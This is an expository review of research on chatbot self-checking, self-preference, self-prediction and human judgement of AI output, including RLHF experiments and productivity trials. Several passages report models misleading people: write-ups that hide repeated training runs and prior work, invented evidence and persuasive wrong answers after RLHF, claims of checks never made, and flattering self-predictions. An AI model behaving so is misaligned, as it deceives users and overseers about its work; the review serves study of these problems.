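A chatbot can also appear to check its work without really doing so. In *Verification Behavior Across Five Qwen2.5-Instruct Checkpoints*, Yin (2026) gave five Qwen models three reports with faulty reasoning. In one, a company claimed its users were satisfied, based on a survey that only 0.32% of them had answered, and most respondents were daily users. Some prompts asked only for an evaluation, while others set out a seven-step procedure that included questioning the data, verifying key results by another method and stating the limits of the conclusion.

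All 60 responses from the four larger models contained a section on limits or untested predictions with the procedure, and none did without it. But only 1 response in 60 carried out a real diagnostic check, with or without the procedure. The one with the procedure calculated a margin of error for the survey. Its arithmetic was slightly wrong, and even a correct calculation would have missed the overrepresentation of daily users.

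Yin's standard for a real check was strict. One response correctly objected that a report on successful start-ups had not looked at any failures, but this did not count because it was a criticism and not a diagnostic test. Two AI models did the rating, and there were only three tasks. Even so, these limitations would not easily explain the gap between 60 and 1. A "Verification" section in the manager's memo would deserve no more trust than its "Weaknesses" section.

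Larger models also overstate their work, though usually less crudely. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing time each to invent a method for improving a trained model. Epoch compared their methods with one from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain once Epoch allowed for slower training, and Fable's did not improve performance.

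Their write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a useless method more likely to score well by chance. The records of their work show that both recognised this would inflate their scores, but Fable mentioned the repeats only in passing and Sol left them out. Both described their methods in detail but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. A reader could have checked every sentence, found each one accurate, and still believed that the methods were new and useful. The manager's memo, with its mild list of weaknesses, misled her in a similar way.

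A model can also report a mistake openly without noticing that it is one. In another Epoch project, *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) had GPT-6 Astra run a small experiment on other models. Astra allowed them too little text to work with, so 22% of the runs produced no answer, and it presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. If someone had asked Astra whether the finding was real, it would have started from the same misunderstanding. Both projects involved long research tasks and a handful of models, so they give no rate for ordinary answers, but they show that the problem still occurs in the best models.

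### Self-preference

When a chatbot scores its own answer, it may favour the answer because it wrote it. Researchers call this self-preference. Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026), in *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, had OpenAI's o1 and nine teaching assistants write feedback on 90 answers from programming students. Three researchers and a language model then scored the feedback on five criteria, such as whether it identified a flaw without giving the solution away. The model gave its own feedback higher scores than the researchers did, although the researchers also thought that its feedback was better on average than the assistants'.

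A common difficulty in measuring self-preference is that a model ranking its own answer first may simply have written the best one. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) addresses this by comparing how different judges rank the same answer to a medical question. Every model ranked its own answer higher than outside models ranked it, even models whose answers rarely came first. Models also favoured answers from others in the same family by about as much.

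Two remedies made little difference to the bias. Removing the scoring criteria did not weaken it, so the judging models were not just rewarding answers that happened to fit the criteria. Telling them which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about 8%, although one would expect it to grow. A user who pastes the memo into a new conversation without saying where it came from may therefore get nearly the same inflated score, at least from the same model.

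More capable models don't necessarily judge their own work more fairly. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studied 20 models. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), the study found that greater capability did not reduce the bias and could make it worse. Epoch AI found the same bias in some of the newest models when it tested them on the kind of work its employees do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and that models preferred their own output to better work by people.

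*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that much of models' apparent preference for their own answers comes from not knowing the right ones. A model that got a sum wrong may be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote it. The paper therefore uses models of similar ability as a baseline and counts only the preference that goes beyond it. On a set of mathematics problems, this removed almost 99% of the measured self-preference on average, and 5 of the 11 models no longer showed any. But most of the models still showed a clear preference for their own answers on multiple-choice questions covering many subjects.

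The manager gets the same score whether the chatbot is biased toward its own memo or lacks the information to detect what is missing. The cause matters when she looks for a better judge. Another company's chatbot might not be biased toward the memo, but if it has no more information about four-day weeks, it could also fail to detect that the memo leaves out customers.

Users might see a chatbot as dependable if it agrees with itself. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) asked ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to produce something to a specification and then judge whether it met the specification. For instance, a model might have to give an example of a concept and then decide whether the example was valid. They compared the results with how often each model repeated medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed.

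Models that agreed with themselves more also repeated more of the mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on a test of medical knowledge. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, a model with self-agreement 0.1 higher had about 12% higher odds of repeating a mistake. The link depended heavily on one test, in which a model wrote a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then had to judge it. A model that accepts its own incomplete reasoning may also give medical advice that is broadly correct but leaves out a safety warning.

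The evidence for this link is modest (p = 0.036, with only ten models), and the link appeared only in comparisons between models. Within a single model, the concepts where it agreed with itself most were not the ones where it made the most mistakes. The study doesn't show that consistency causes errors, but it also doesn't support the idea that a chatbot's approval of its own answer makes the answer safer.

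### Asking a chatbot how it behaves

Some users ask about the chatbot instead of the answer. The manager might ask, "Would you tell me if my plan were bad?", which requires the chatbot to predict its own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared such predictions with actual behaviour for 12 model set-ups on nine tests. The sycophancy test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer under pushback in each of many school and university subjects, and the model had to predict those rates.

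When the models had only a description of the situation, their predictions were almost unrelated to what they did. The average correlation was 0.04, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. On the sycophancy test, the model Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would give way 0% of the time in every subject.

When Blandfort and Pawar showed the models the exact test questions, the correlation rose to 0.24. It was 0.28 when they instead asked the models how "capable AI agents in general" would behave on the same questions. Other models' answers about themselves gave a higher correlation still, at 0.35. The models apparently drew on a general picture of how AI systems behave and had little special knowledge of themselves.

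The models also gave more flattering answers when asked about themselves. On tests where a high rate was harmful, they predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The more advanced models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better at predicting their own behaviour, although the data can't exclude a small improvement. If the manager's chatbot promised to be frank with her, she would learn from that promise how AI systems usually describe themselves.

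### Checks that add evidence

A self-check is more useful when the chatbot has to consult something outside the conversation. Many chatbots can now search the web, open documents and run code. The result of a calculation run as code, or of a catalogue search for a study, can contradict the chatbot's first answer. The user still needs to know that the search took place, as Schwartz's experience shows.

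*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes using a program to check a model's claims against records of its tool use. When the model calls a search or another tool, the software that runs the tool saves the result in a receipt, with a digital signature that the model cannot forge. If the model reports five emails and the receipt shows three, or if it describes a search that has no receipt, the program flags the claim. Under this system, ChatGPT's claim to have double-checked *Varghese* would have had no receipt.

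Basu tested this on 1,800 scenarios, two-thirds of which contained a planted error. The program caught 94.2% of the invented tool calls and 87.6% of the wrong counts. Where no receipts were available, opening every web address a system cited caught 78.4% of the invented addresses. Planted errors may be easier to catch than those models make themselves. These checks also don't show whether a real page supports the claim, so Gemini's documents on the summit that never took place would have passed.

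Yuan's experiments show that outside information also matters when a chatbot revises its work. In one version, when an answer broke a requirement, Yuan only told the model to answer again and meet all the requirements. With the 7-billion-parameter model, 12 answers passed only after this request and 10 passed only before it, a net gain of two. Another version named the broken requirement and its target, and also controlled the length as the model wrote. This time, 57 answers passed only with the help and 3 passed only without it.

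But passing the check didn't make the answers better. In one sample, AI judges considered 57 of 60 original answers usable, but only 36 after the model had rewritten them to meet the requirements. The checking program also made mistakes. An audit of 94 cases in which the program had reported a broken requirement about structure, such as the number of items in a list, found that the program was right in only 30. Often it had failed to recognise a list. Yuan corrected the program, which then got 173 of 176 verdicts right, but these were the same cases that had guided the corrections.

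Language models can check answers reasonably well against a narrow rule that someone else has written. Chen, Haldar and colleagues cite a study of feedback on school mathematics in which GPT-4 agreed with human evaluators 76% of the time on five yes-or-no criteria, such as whether the feedback revealed the answer. In Yuan's audit, two AI models independently reviewed 214 of the program's verdicts and agreed on 187. Comparing reviews this way is useful for finding doubtful cases, although two models can share a mistake. The models were less dependable when a rule required rejecting every answer. In a small sample, Yuan rejected every answer to seven prompts because all were too short, but one of the models agreed on only two of those prompts and tended to pick the closest answer instead.

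A new conversation can also help, as Brooks found with Gemini, because it contains none of the earlier reassurances. The manager would have to describe the plan without revealing that it is hers, and the new chatbot would still need a search tool to check whether the five studies exist.

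## How well users spot errors and judge their own results

The manager still has to decide whether to believe the memo, whatever the chatbot reports about its own work. She will probably also judge how well she did with the chatbot's help, and may conclude that it saved her an afternoon. Researchers can check both kinds of judgement by using questions whose answers they know, or by having people do similar work with and without a chatbot.

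Calibration is the match between how confident someone is and how often they are right. If the manager is 90% sure of each of 100 claims and 70 of them are true, she is overconfident by 20 percentage points. To find the invented studies, she needs discrimination, which means being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. A user who knows that a chatbot is right 70% of the time, and gives every answer a 70% chance of being right, is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which answers to reject.

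### An experiment on misleading answers, and its bugs

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge the work of small language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on human ratings. In one task, 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to choose between two answers to a question about a long story. They read the model's argument for one of the answers and could consult the story. In the other task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own test cases. Evaluators in both tasks earned more money for correct judgements.

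Wen and colleagues trained the question-answering model once with ratings of arguments about similar questions and once with voters' preferences from Chatbot Arena. They had no large set of ratings for programs, so they rewarded the programming model when its programs passed their two easiest tests. This imitated the students, who in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| What the training rewarded | Judgements that were wrong, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
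|---|---|---|
| Story questions: ratings of similar arguments | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Story questions: Chatbot Arena preferences | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs: passing the two easiest tests | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

After training, the models were hardly more accurate, but people approved their answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, evaluators misjudged more than half of the trained model's answers. They used the full three minutes both before and after the training, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so lack of effort doesn't explain these results.

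Both versions of the question-answering model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more convincing. In one case it made up a passage full of statistics, and the evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree. The trained coding model's programs were also harder to read. One passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3%.

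Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later found serious bugs in the training, described in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). The model that scored the arguments during training was never given the story, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right. The model being trained was given only a short extract, which in about 86% to 88% of cases did not contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original code, the model learned to choose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

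Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full story and replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas accuracy had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment. However, they corrected only the set-up with Chatbot Arena preferences, one of three, and did not repeat the human evaluations. They found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming experiment had also been cut short, but they did not rerun it.

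Wen's team replied that popular training software often shortens texts, and that many companies may lack the computing power to process them in full. They said they had withheld the story from the scoring model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article. They stood by their claim that the model had learned to mislead people though no one intended it to. But the original paper mentions neither the shortened texts nor the missing story, and presents the training as standard practice.

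This criticism does not invalidate the human judgements. People did accept far more wrong answers from the trained models, so the experiment shows how convincing a model can become when it is rewarded for persuasion and can rarely work out the truth. But it is poor evidence of how much ordinary training makes errors harder to spot. Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead, and that training on users' feedback has already had this effect.

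The dispute is partly about how often raters can check what they are rating. A user who gives a memo a thumbs-up without looking up its citations is in much the same position as the scoring model that was not given the story. Even before the training, evaluators who could read the story or run the program accepted between 30% and 47% of the wrong answers.

### Confidence that users cannot see

A language model calculates probabilities for the words it might write next, and these contain some information about whether its answer is right. Users normally see only the words. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues measured how much of this information fails to reach users.

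The 301 participants each read 40 questions with a model's answers, usually including an explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. Some groups had multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, answered by GPT-3.5 or Google's PaLM 2. Others had short trivia questions, answered by a small version of GPT-4o. The researchers measured the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions as the probability it assigned to its chosen option. For the trivia questions, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it assigned to "true".

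To measure discrimination, suppose someone picks one right answer and one wrong answer at random. The measure, known as the area under the curve or AUC, is the probability that the right one has the higher confidence:

AUC = P(confidence in a right answer > confidence in a wrong answer)

On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfectly telling correct answers from incorrect ones scores 1, the models' hidden confidence scored about 0.75 on the multiple-choice questions and 0.78 on the trivia. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored between 0.59 and 0.60.

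That gap affects how many wrong answers a user accepts. Suppose, for illustration, that confidence in right answers and in wrong answers follows two bell curves of the same width. A user with a score of 0.60 who accepts 80% of the right answers will also accept about 69% of the wrong ones. With a score of 0.75, she would accept about 46% of them. If 80% of all the answers are right, only 82% of those she accepts will be right in the first case, and 88% in the second. Her unaided impression is then about as informative as the weak checklists described earlier.

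The trivia result also qualifies the case against asking a chatbot to check itself. The probability the model assigned to the word "true" separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well. But a chatbot that only answers "yes" leaves this information out, so the user sees the same word whether the probability was 55% or 99%.

In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied how sure the explanation sounded and how long it was. Participants were more confident in answers that began "I am sure" than in those that began "I am not sure". They were also more confident in answers with longer explanations, although the extra length did not help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their discrimination score was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when they saw only the answer and a statement of the model's confidence.

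Expressions of doubt help only if they match the model's hidden confidence. The researchers simulated a chatbot whose wording matches its hidden confidence by keeping only the responses where the two agreed. Participants' calibration and discrimination both improved. The experiment also suggests that the manager would take the "high" and "moderate" labels in her memo seriously, whether or not they matched the chatbot's hidden confidence.

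Participants overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, but the choice of questions may explain part of this. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, and the models answered only 50% to 55% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. Participants who expected a better chatbot might have been right about its usual performance. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is harder to attribute to the choice of questions because the models' confidence was still a good indicator of which answers were wrong.

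The models are old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes on questions like these, so users are more often right to trust them but no better at finding the mistakes that remain. A later experiment with a fuller version of GPT-4o had a similar result. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), participants could question the chatbot as much as they liked before answering logic problems. Their confidence in their final answers had a discrimination score of 0.62.

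*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reviews related studies published up to March 2026. In one, people's confidence in their own judgement moved towards the confidence an AI system expressed, and the effect lasted after the system was gone. Feedback on whether they were right reduced the effect but did not remove it. Another study found that explanations can improve people's judgement when they show where the model's reasoning differs from the person's own. The manager's memo pointed out no such differences, because its reasoning matched hers throughout.

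### How people rate their own work with a chatbot

Fernandes and colleagues mainly asked whether people know how well they have done with a chatbot's help. In their first study, 246 people solved 20 logical reasoning problems from the admission test for American law schools, with ChatGPT beside the questions. They had to send it at least one message per problem, and afterwards they estimated how many problems they had got right.

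Participants using ChatGPT solved 13.0 problems on average but thought they had solved 16.5. In an earlier study, 3,543 people solved an average of 9.5 of the same problems without AI, so the chatbot probably helped a good deal. But ChatGPT working alone averaged 13.7, slightly more than the people using it.

Participants seem to have overrated themselves largely because they overrated the chatbot. They thought it would have solved 17.7 of the problems alone, about four more than it did. Working through the problems didn't correct their expectations. Before starting, they predicted they would score 16.0 with the chatbot's help, which was closer to their actual score than their estimate at the end.

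Participants' estimates also only weakly reflected how well they had done. The lowest-scoring group averaged 10.8 and the highest-scoring group got 16, but their average estimates were only about two points apart. Many participants said they had just pasted in the questions and trusted the answers. People who rely on the same chatbot in this way may have much the same experience whether its answers are right or wrong.

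The second study, with 452 people, added a group without AI. Participants in both groups expected extra pay if they estimated their scores accurately.

| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Problems they thought they had solved | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Mistakes made | 6.7 | 10.3 |
| Mistakes they thought they had made | 2.9 | 6.4 |

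Chatbot users still overestimated their scores when promised money. But people without AI overestimated theirs by just as many points, so this comparison does not show that the chatbot increased overconfidence. In the first study, overconfidence was higher with ChatGPT than in the earlier sample without it, according to a statistical model, but the earlier sample came from a different study.

The results are less reassuring when measured by mistakes. People without AI thought they had made about 62% as many mistakes as they really had, while people with ChatGPT thought they had made about 43% as many. The number of unnoticed mistakes may matter more than the score to someone deciding how carefully to recheck her work. By that measure, the ChatGPT users still did slightly better on these problems, with 3.8 unnoticed mistakes against 3.9.

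A newer experiment found no overconfidence. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, August 2026), 704 people practised fraction arithmetic, some without AI and others with an assistant that gave full answers only on request. They then predicted how many of six new problems they would solve without help, before taking the test. All five groups underestimated themselves, by an average of 0.93 problems for those who had practised without AI and 0.53 for those who had used the ordinary assistant. The groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.219).

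These people were predicting their results on a later test that they would take alone, whereas Fernandes and colleagues' participants were rating work they had already done with the chatbot. Maier and colleagues also showed participants the correct solution after every practice problem. Someone who has just seen how she did on ten problems can reasonably predict how she will do on the next six. The manager received no feedback of this kind on her memo. Fewer than 40% of the people with the ordinary assistant ever asked it for a complete answer, which means many of them had done most of the practice themselves.

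Although the average errors were small, the standard deviation was about 1.6 problems in every group, so many people were off by two or more out of six. The analysis was exploratory and can't rule out a modest effect of AI use, but the experiment is good evidence that using a chatbot does not inevitably make people overconfident.

People may misjudge how much they have learned when they practise with an AI tutor. Koch describes a field experiment with 994 students who practised mathematics over a school term. Those with an unrestricted GPT-4 tutor did 48% better during practice than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. Maier and colleagues note that the students did not recognise this decline. Their good practice results were partly due to the tutor, and they apparently had no clear sign of how much.

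### The missing comparison

People often judge a chatbot by how much time it saved them. *Confirmation bias in AI experimentation* (Wierda, 2026), a set of slides for a discussion forum in April, describes a PhD student who needed to fit and plot some data. After ten minutes of trying with a chatbot, he had working code. He was delighted, because it would have taken him 30 minutes otherwise. Wierda, who was watching, thought it would have taken her five minutes at most.

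Only the ten minutes with the chatbot took place. The student's saving of 20 minutes assumes that she would have needed half an hour without it, and Wierda's loss of five minutes assumes that he would have needed only five. Wierda calls both remarks examples of confirmation bias. They may be, but either could also be correct, because each was estimating their own speed. The example shows that a satisfied user and a sceptical one can watch the same work and both come away with their opinions strengthened.

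Researchers can test whether AI makes people faster by randomly choosing which of many tasks they do with it. This avoids having people repeat a task, since the second attempt would benefit from the first. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, ran such a trial between February and June 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they worked on, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. On average, the programmers thought AI had made them roughly 20% faster, so they overestimated its effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

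This finding of a slowdown is out of date. In a second trial, which began in August 2025, METR (2026) collected data on more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers. Ten had taken part in the first trial, and their tasks took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). The 47 newcomers' tasks took 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more). METR believes that AI was speeding programmers up by early 2026, but considers these figures unreliable because so many people no longer wanted to work without it.

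Some programmers refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that take five hours each with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours without it and two hours with it. AI cuts the total from 80 hours to 44, a saving of 45%. If he leaves out the two long tasks, the trial will show no saving.

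METR lists other problems. It had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. One programmer completed none of the tasks he had to do without AI. Others did something else while AI worked on a task, so they struggled to say how long the task had taken. The true time saving is therefore likely to be larger than the trial found, but the data are only weak evidence of how much larger.

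Without a good comparison, researchers have to rely more on what users report. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers, founders and other technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents also estimated how much more valuable their work had become, and the median was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

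Both answers can be right. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of a week, but if she would never have spent a week on it, she has not gained a week's worth of useful work. The manager may have got her memo ten times faster than she could have written it, but a memo that cites three invented studies could be less useful to her board than no memo.

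Respondents' answers still depend on a comparison with work they did not do. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could examine public work by two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. They may have been more realistic than the others or too pessimistic, and the survey can't show which. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email replied, so the respondents may not be typical.

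The respondents also estimated their gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025, when the programmers in the first trial were working more slowly with AI. The two groups did different work, so the trial does not prove the respondents wrong. Today's models are far more capable than those of early 2025, so a user who says that a chatbot saves her time is now more likely to be right, though she still can't tell from her impression alone how much time it saves.

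### What subject knowledge helps with

Users who know a subject can compare a chatbot's answers with what they already know. Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 ChatGPT users for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*. Most said they could judge ChatGPT's accuracy on familiar subjects, while others relied on outside checks. The interviewers did not test these self-reports.

Participants in Steyvers and colleagues' study, who lacked such knowledge, answered multiple-choice questions after seeing the model's answers and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they changed its answer, they were right 33% of the time, whereas the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Wording that matched the model's confidence helped them see which answers were doubtful, but their own answers were no more accurate because they didn't know the correct alternatives.

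In both of Fernandes and colleagues' studies, people who said they had more technical understanding of AI tended to overestimate their scores more. The correlations were small (0.21 and 0.20), so self-reported understanding accounted for only about 4% of the variation in overestimation. But neither study showed any sign that technical understanding made people's estimates more accurate. It may have made them more confident in the chatbot without helping them solve the problems.

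Experts do not catch every kind of error either. Wen and colleagues' students were experienced programmers with ten minutes per program, but before the training they still misjudged 31.3% of the programs. They could read the code, but a few simple tests may miss the unusual case that makes a program fail. The programmers in METR's first trial were experts on their own projects, yet they misjudged how long their work would have taken without AI.

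Users' confidence in their own expertise can help or harm their judgment of AI output. Koch cites a survey of 319 office and professional workers. Those who were more confident in their own abilities reported thinking more critically about AI's output, while those who trusted AI more reported thinking less critically. In another study, with 249 participants, people who overestimated their competence tended to reject AI advice that they should have accepted. An expert who dismisses a correct objection to her plan because it came from a chatbot has also misjudged the answer.

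The manager's knowledge of her business could help her notice the missing objection about customers, but it will help her less with checking the citations. Even a specialist in working hours has not read every study in the field, so a title they don't recognize might be invented or might belong to a real paper they haven't come across.

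## How reliable one person's verdict is

Researchers can test whether a verdict like the manager's would stay the same if someone repeated the evaluation, even though there is no answer key for whether the memo is good. The verdict could change because she might judge the same memo differently next week, or a colleague might judge it differently. The chatbot could also do better or worse on another request, or on the same request a second time.

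Researchers measure each kind of uncertainty differently. They count how often one person repeats her choice to see how consistent she is, and calculate how closely two people's ratings match to see how much they agree. They also put a margin of error around the share of requests on which one chatbot beat another, because that share depends on which requests were chosen.

### The same person on another day

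*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small repeat test from October 2026. Participants took questions from their ChatGPT histories and compared two new answers to each, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. They could call either answer "much better" or "slightly better", or say that the two were about the same. Ten participants judged some of the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices.

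They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). They chose the same answer again in 34 of the 46 cases where they had first called it "much better" (74%), and in 17 of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better" (59%).

A simple model shows what 68% means for a single verdict. Suppose that for each pair a person has one answer she usually prefers, and that on any given day she picks it with probability q. Then

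P(same choice on both days) = q² + (1 − q)²

This equals 0.68 when q is 0.8, that is, when about one verdict in five would go against her usual preference. The model leaves out ties and treats all pairs as equally hard, so it is only a rough guide.

With only 75 comparisons by ten people, the gap between strong and weak preferences could be due to chance. Some people may have remembered their first choice, which would make them look more consistent than they are. The researchers also used a language model to select pairs whose answers differed substantially, and people may well be less consistent when two answers are nearly alike.

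In November, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) reported steadier ratings in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*. Eight people rated the similarity of pairs of chatbot answers from 1 to 5, first overall and, a day later, separately for meaning and form. In each round, everyone saw three pairs twice, with the answers in reverse order the second time. Out of 24 repeats on each scale, they gave the same rating 16 times for overall similarity, 18 for form and 19 for meaning, and no rating changed by more than one point.

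However, participants saw the repeated items in the same sitting, after at least 12 other items, and both rounds together took about an hour. They also rated how similar two answers were, not how good they were. If the manager's scores can change by a point from one reading to the next, a memo that gets four out of five may not be worse than one that gets five.

A person's consistency also depends on what she is judging. In *How Reliable is AI-Generated Audio Description?*, Rios, Fischer and Ebling (2026) had two professionals, one in Italian and one in German, each judge 30 groups of film scene descriptions for blind viewers twice. They measured consistency with kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For overall quality, kappa was 0.72 for the Italian professional and 0.80 for the German one. It was also fairly high for whether the wording sounded like English,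 but only 0.04, barely above chance, for whether a description had a "contextual gap".

### Ratings without an opinion behind them

Someone who changes her rating of a chatbot answer has not necessarily changed her mind, because she may have had no opinion to begin with. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) sorts such ratings into four categories. A "non-attitude" comes from someone who has no real view but answers because the form requires it. A "constructed preference" is one she forms on the spot from whatever comes to mind. A "measurement artifact" results from a failure in the rating process, such as careless reading. A "genuine preference" reflects her actual values or tastes, even if they are not fully settled.

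In PRISM, a large collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 cases in which the same person had rated two very similar exchanges. In 136 of these, or 20%, the two ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In 44 of the 136, the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine preference.

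One person rated the same reply to "Hello", a greeting and an offer of help, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, since there is little in a greeting to have an opinion about. Another person rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 once and 54 another time. They call this a constructed preference, because the answer could seem balanced or evasive depending on how the reader looked at it that day. Someone also rated a reply that simply repeated the prompt at 47 and then at 1, which the researchers attribute to careless reading.

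The 44 cases don't show how common non-attitudes are, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent. The classification also relied partly on the content of the exchange, so a greeting was likely to count as a non-attitude whatever the rater was thinking. The categories are still useful for interpreting the manager's verdict. Her liking for short paragraphs is probably genuine and would be the same on a second reading, but how frank she finds the section on weaknesses may depend on whether she has just come from a meeting about staffing.

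A user might not notice that her verdict has changed. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that people who compared AI answers did not notice when researchers swapped their stated preference for the opposite one. If people accept the opposite of their own verdict, their ability to explain a score is poor evidence that they would give it again.

### Another person

Two people's ratings of the same text usually differ more than one person's repeated ratings of it. In *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), professional translators scored translations from 0 to 100. Under an existing scoring method, two scores by the same translator for the same text differed by 5.9 points on average, while scores by two different translators differed by 15.9.

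A single outside rating may reveal little, as Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues show in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?* (June 2026). They had 124 crowd workers read conversations in which one person recommended films to another, and rate them on a five-point scale for 18 qualities, such as accuracy and rapport. After removing seven careless workers, they had 1,053 evaluations of 200 conversations, at least four for each.

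Müller and colleagues measured the reliability of a single rating as the share of the variation in ratings that came from real differences between conversations:

reliability = variation between conversations / (variation between conversations + variation between raters + leftover variation)

The share of variation in scores that came from what was being rated ranged from 12% for how human the recommender seemed to 30% for accuracy and satisfaction. For accuracy and satisfaction, the other 70% came from who was rating and from noise.

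Averaging several people's ratings helps, because their individual quirks partly cancel out. If one rating has reliability r, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k ratings:

reliability of the average = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

With r = 0.30, the average of five raters' scores has a reliability of 0.68 (1.5/2.2), and the average of ten has a reliability of 0.81 (3/3.7). Müller and colleagues had just over five ratings per conversation, and their average accuracy ratings had a reliability of 0.69, as the formula predicts. With r = 0.12, ten raters reach only 0.58, and it takes 30 to reach 0.80, a common target.

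The formula applies to ratings by different people whose errors are unrelated. If the manager scored her memo five times and took the average, she would reduce the effect of her moods but not of her habits, such as being strict or caring a lot about layout. Such habits can be stable. In *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), people who rated emotional situations tended to differ from the average in the same way on both halves of the items. Qiu and colleagues' participants were fairly consistent in their own judgments of similarity of meaning, but agreement between them was only 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, another scale on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

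Differences in strictness caused much of the disagreement in Müller and colleagues' study. When agreement was measured by whether people gave the same score, reliability fell to zero for 17 of the 18 qualities, although people agreed somewhat on which conversations were better. Rios and colleagues used only one professional per language. The Italian professional never gave five stars, even to descriptions written by people, so they could not tell how far the lower Italian scores reflected worse descriptions rather than a stricter judge. Likewise, a manager's score of four out of five means little to someone who doesn't know how she usually scores.

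Asking one person more questions is also no substitute for asking more people. Müller and colleagues found that many of the 18 ratings rose and fell together, as if the raters had formed one general impression and used it to answer many of the questions. The raters were judging conversations between other people, so these numbers may not apply exactly to a chatbot's own users. But a board member who reads the manager's memo also took no part in the conversation that produced it.

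Agreement between people varies widely by task. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 studies in which people had labelled texts. Krippendorff's alpha between people averaged 0.61 in the seven studies with higher agreement and 0.28 in the other seven. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people judged each chatbot reply, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the replies. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed 56% of the time about which argument was more persuasive, with an alpha of 0.12.

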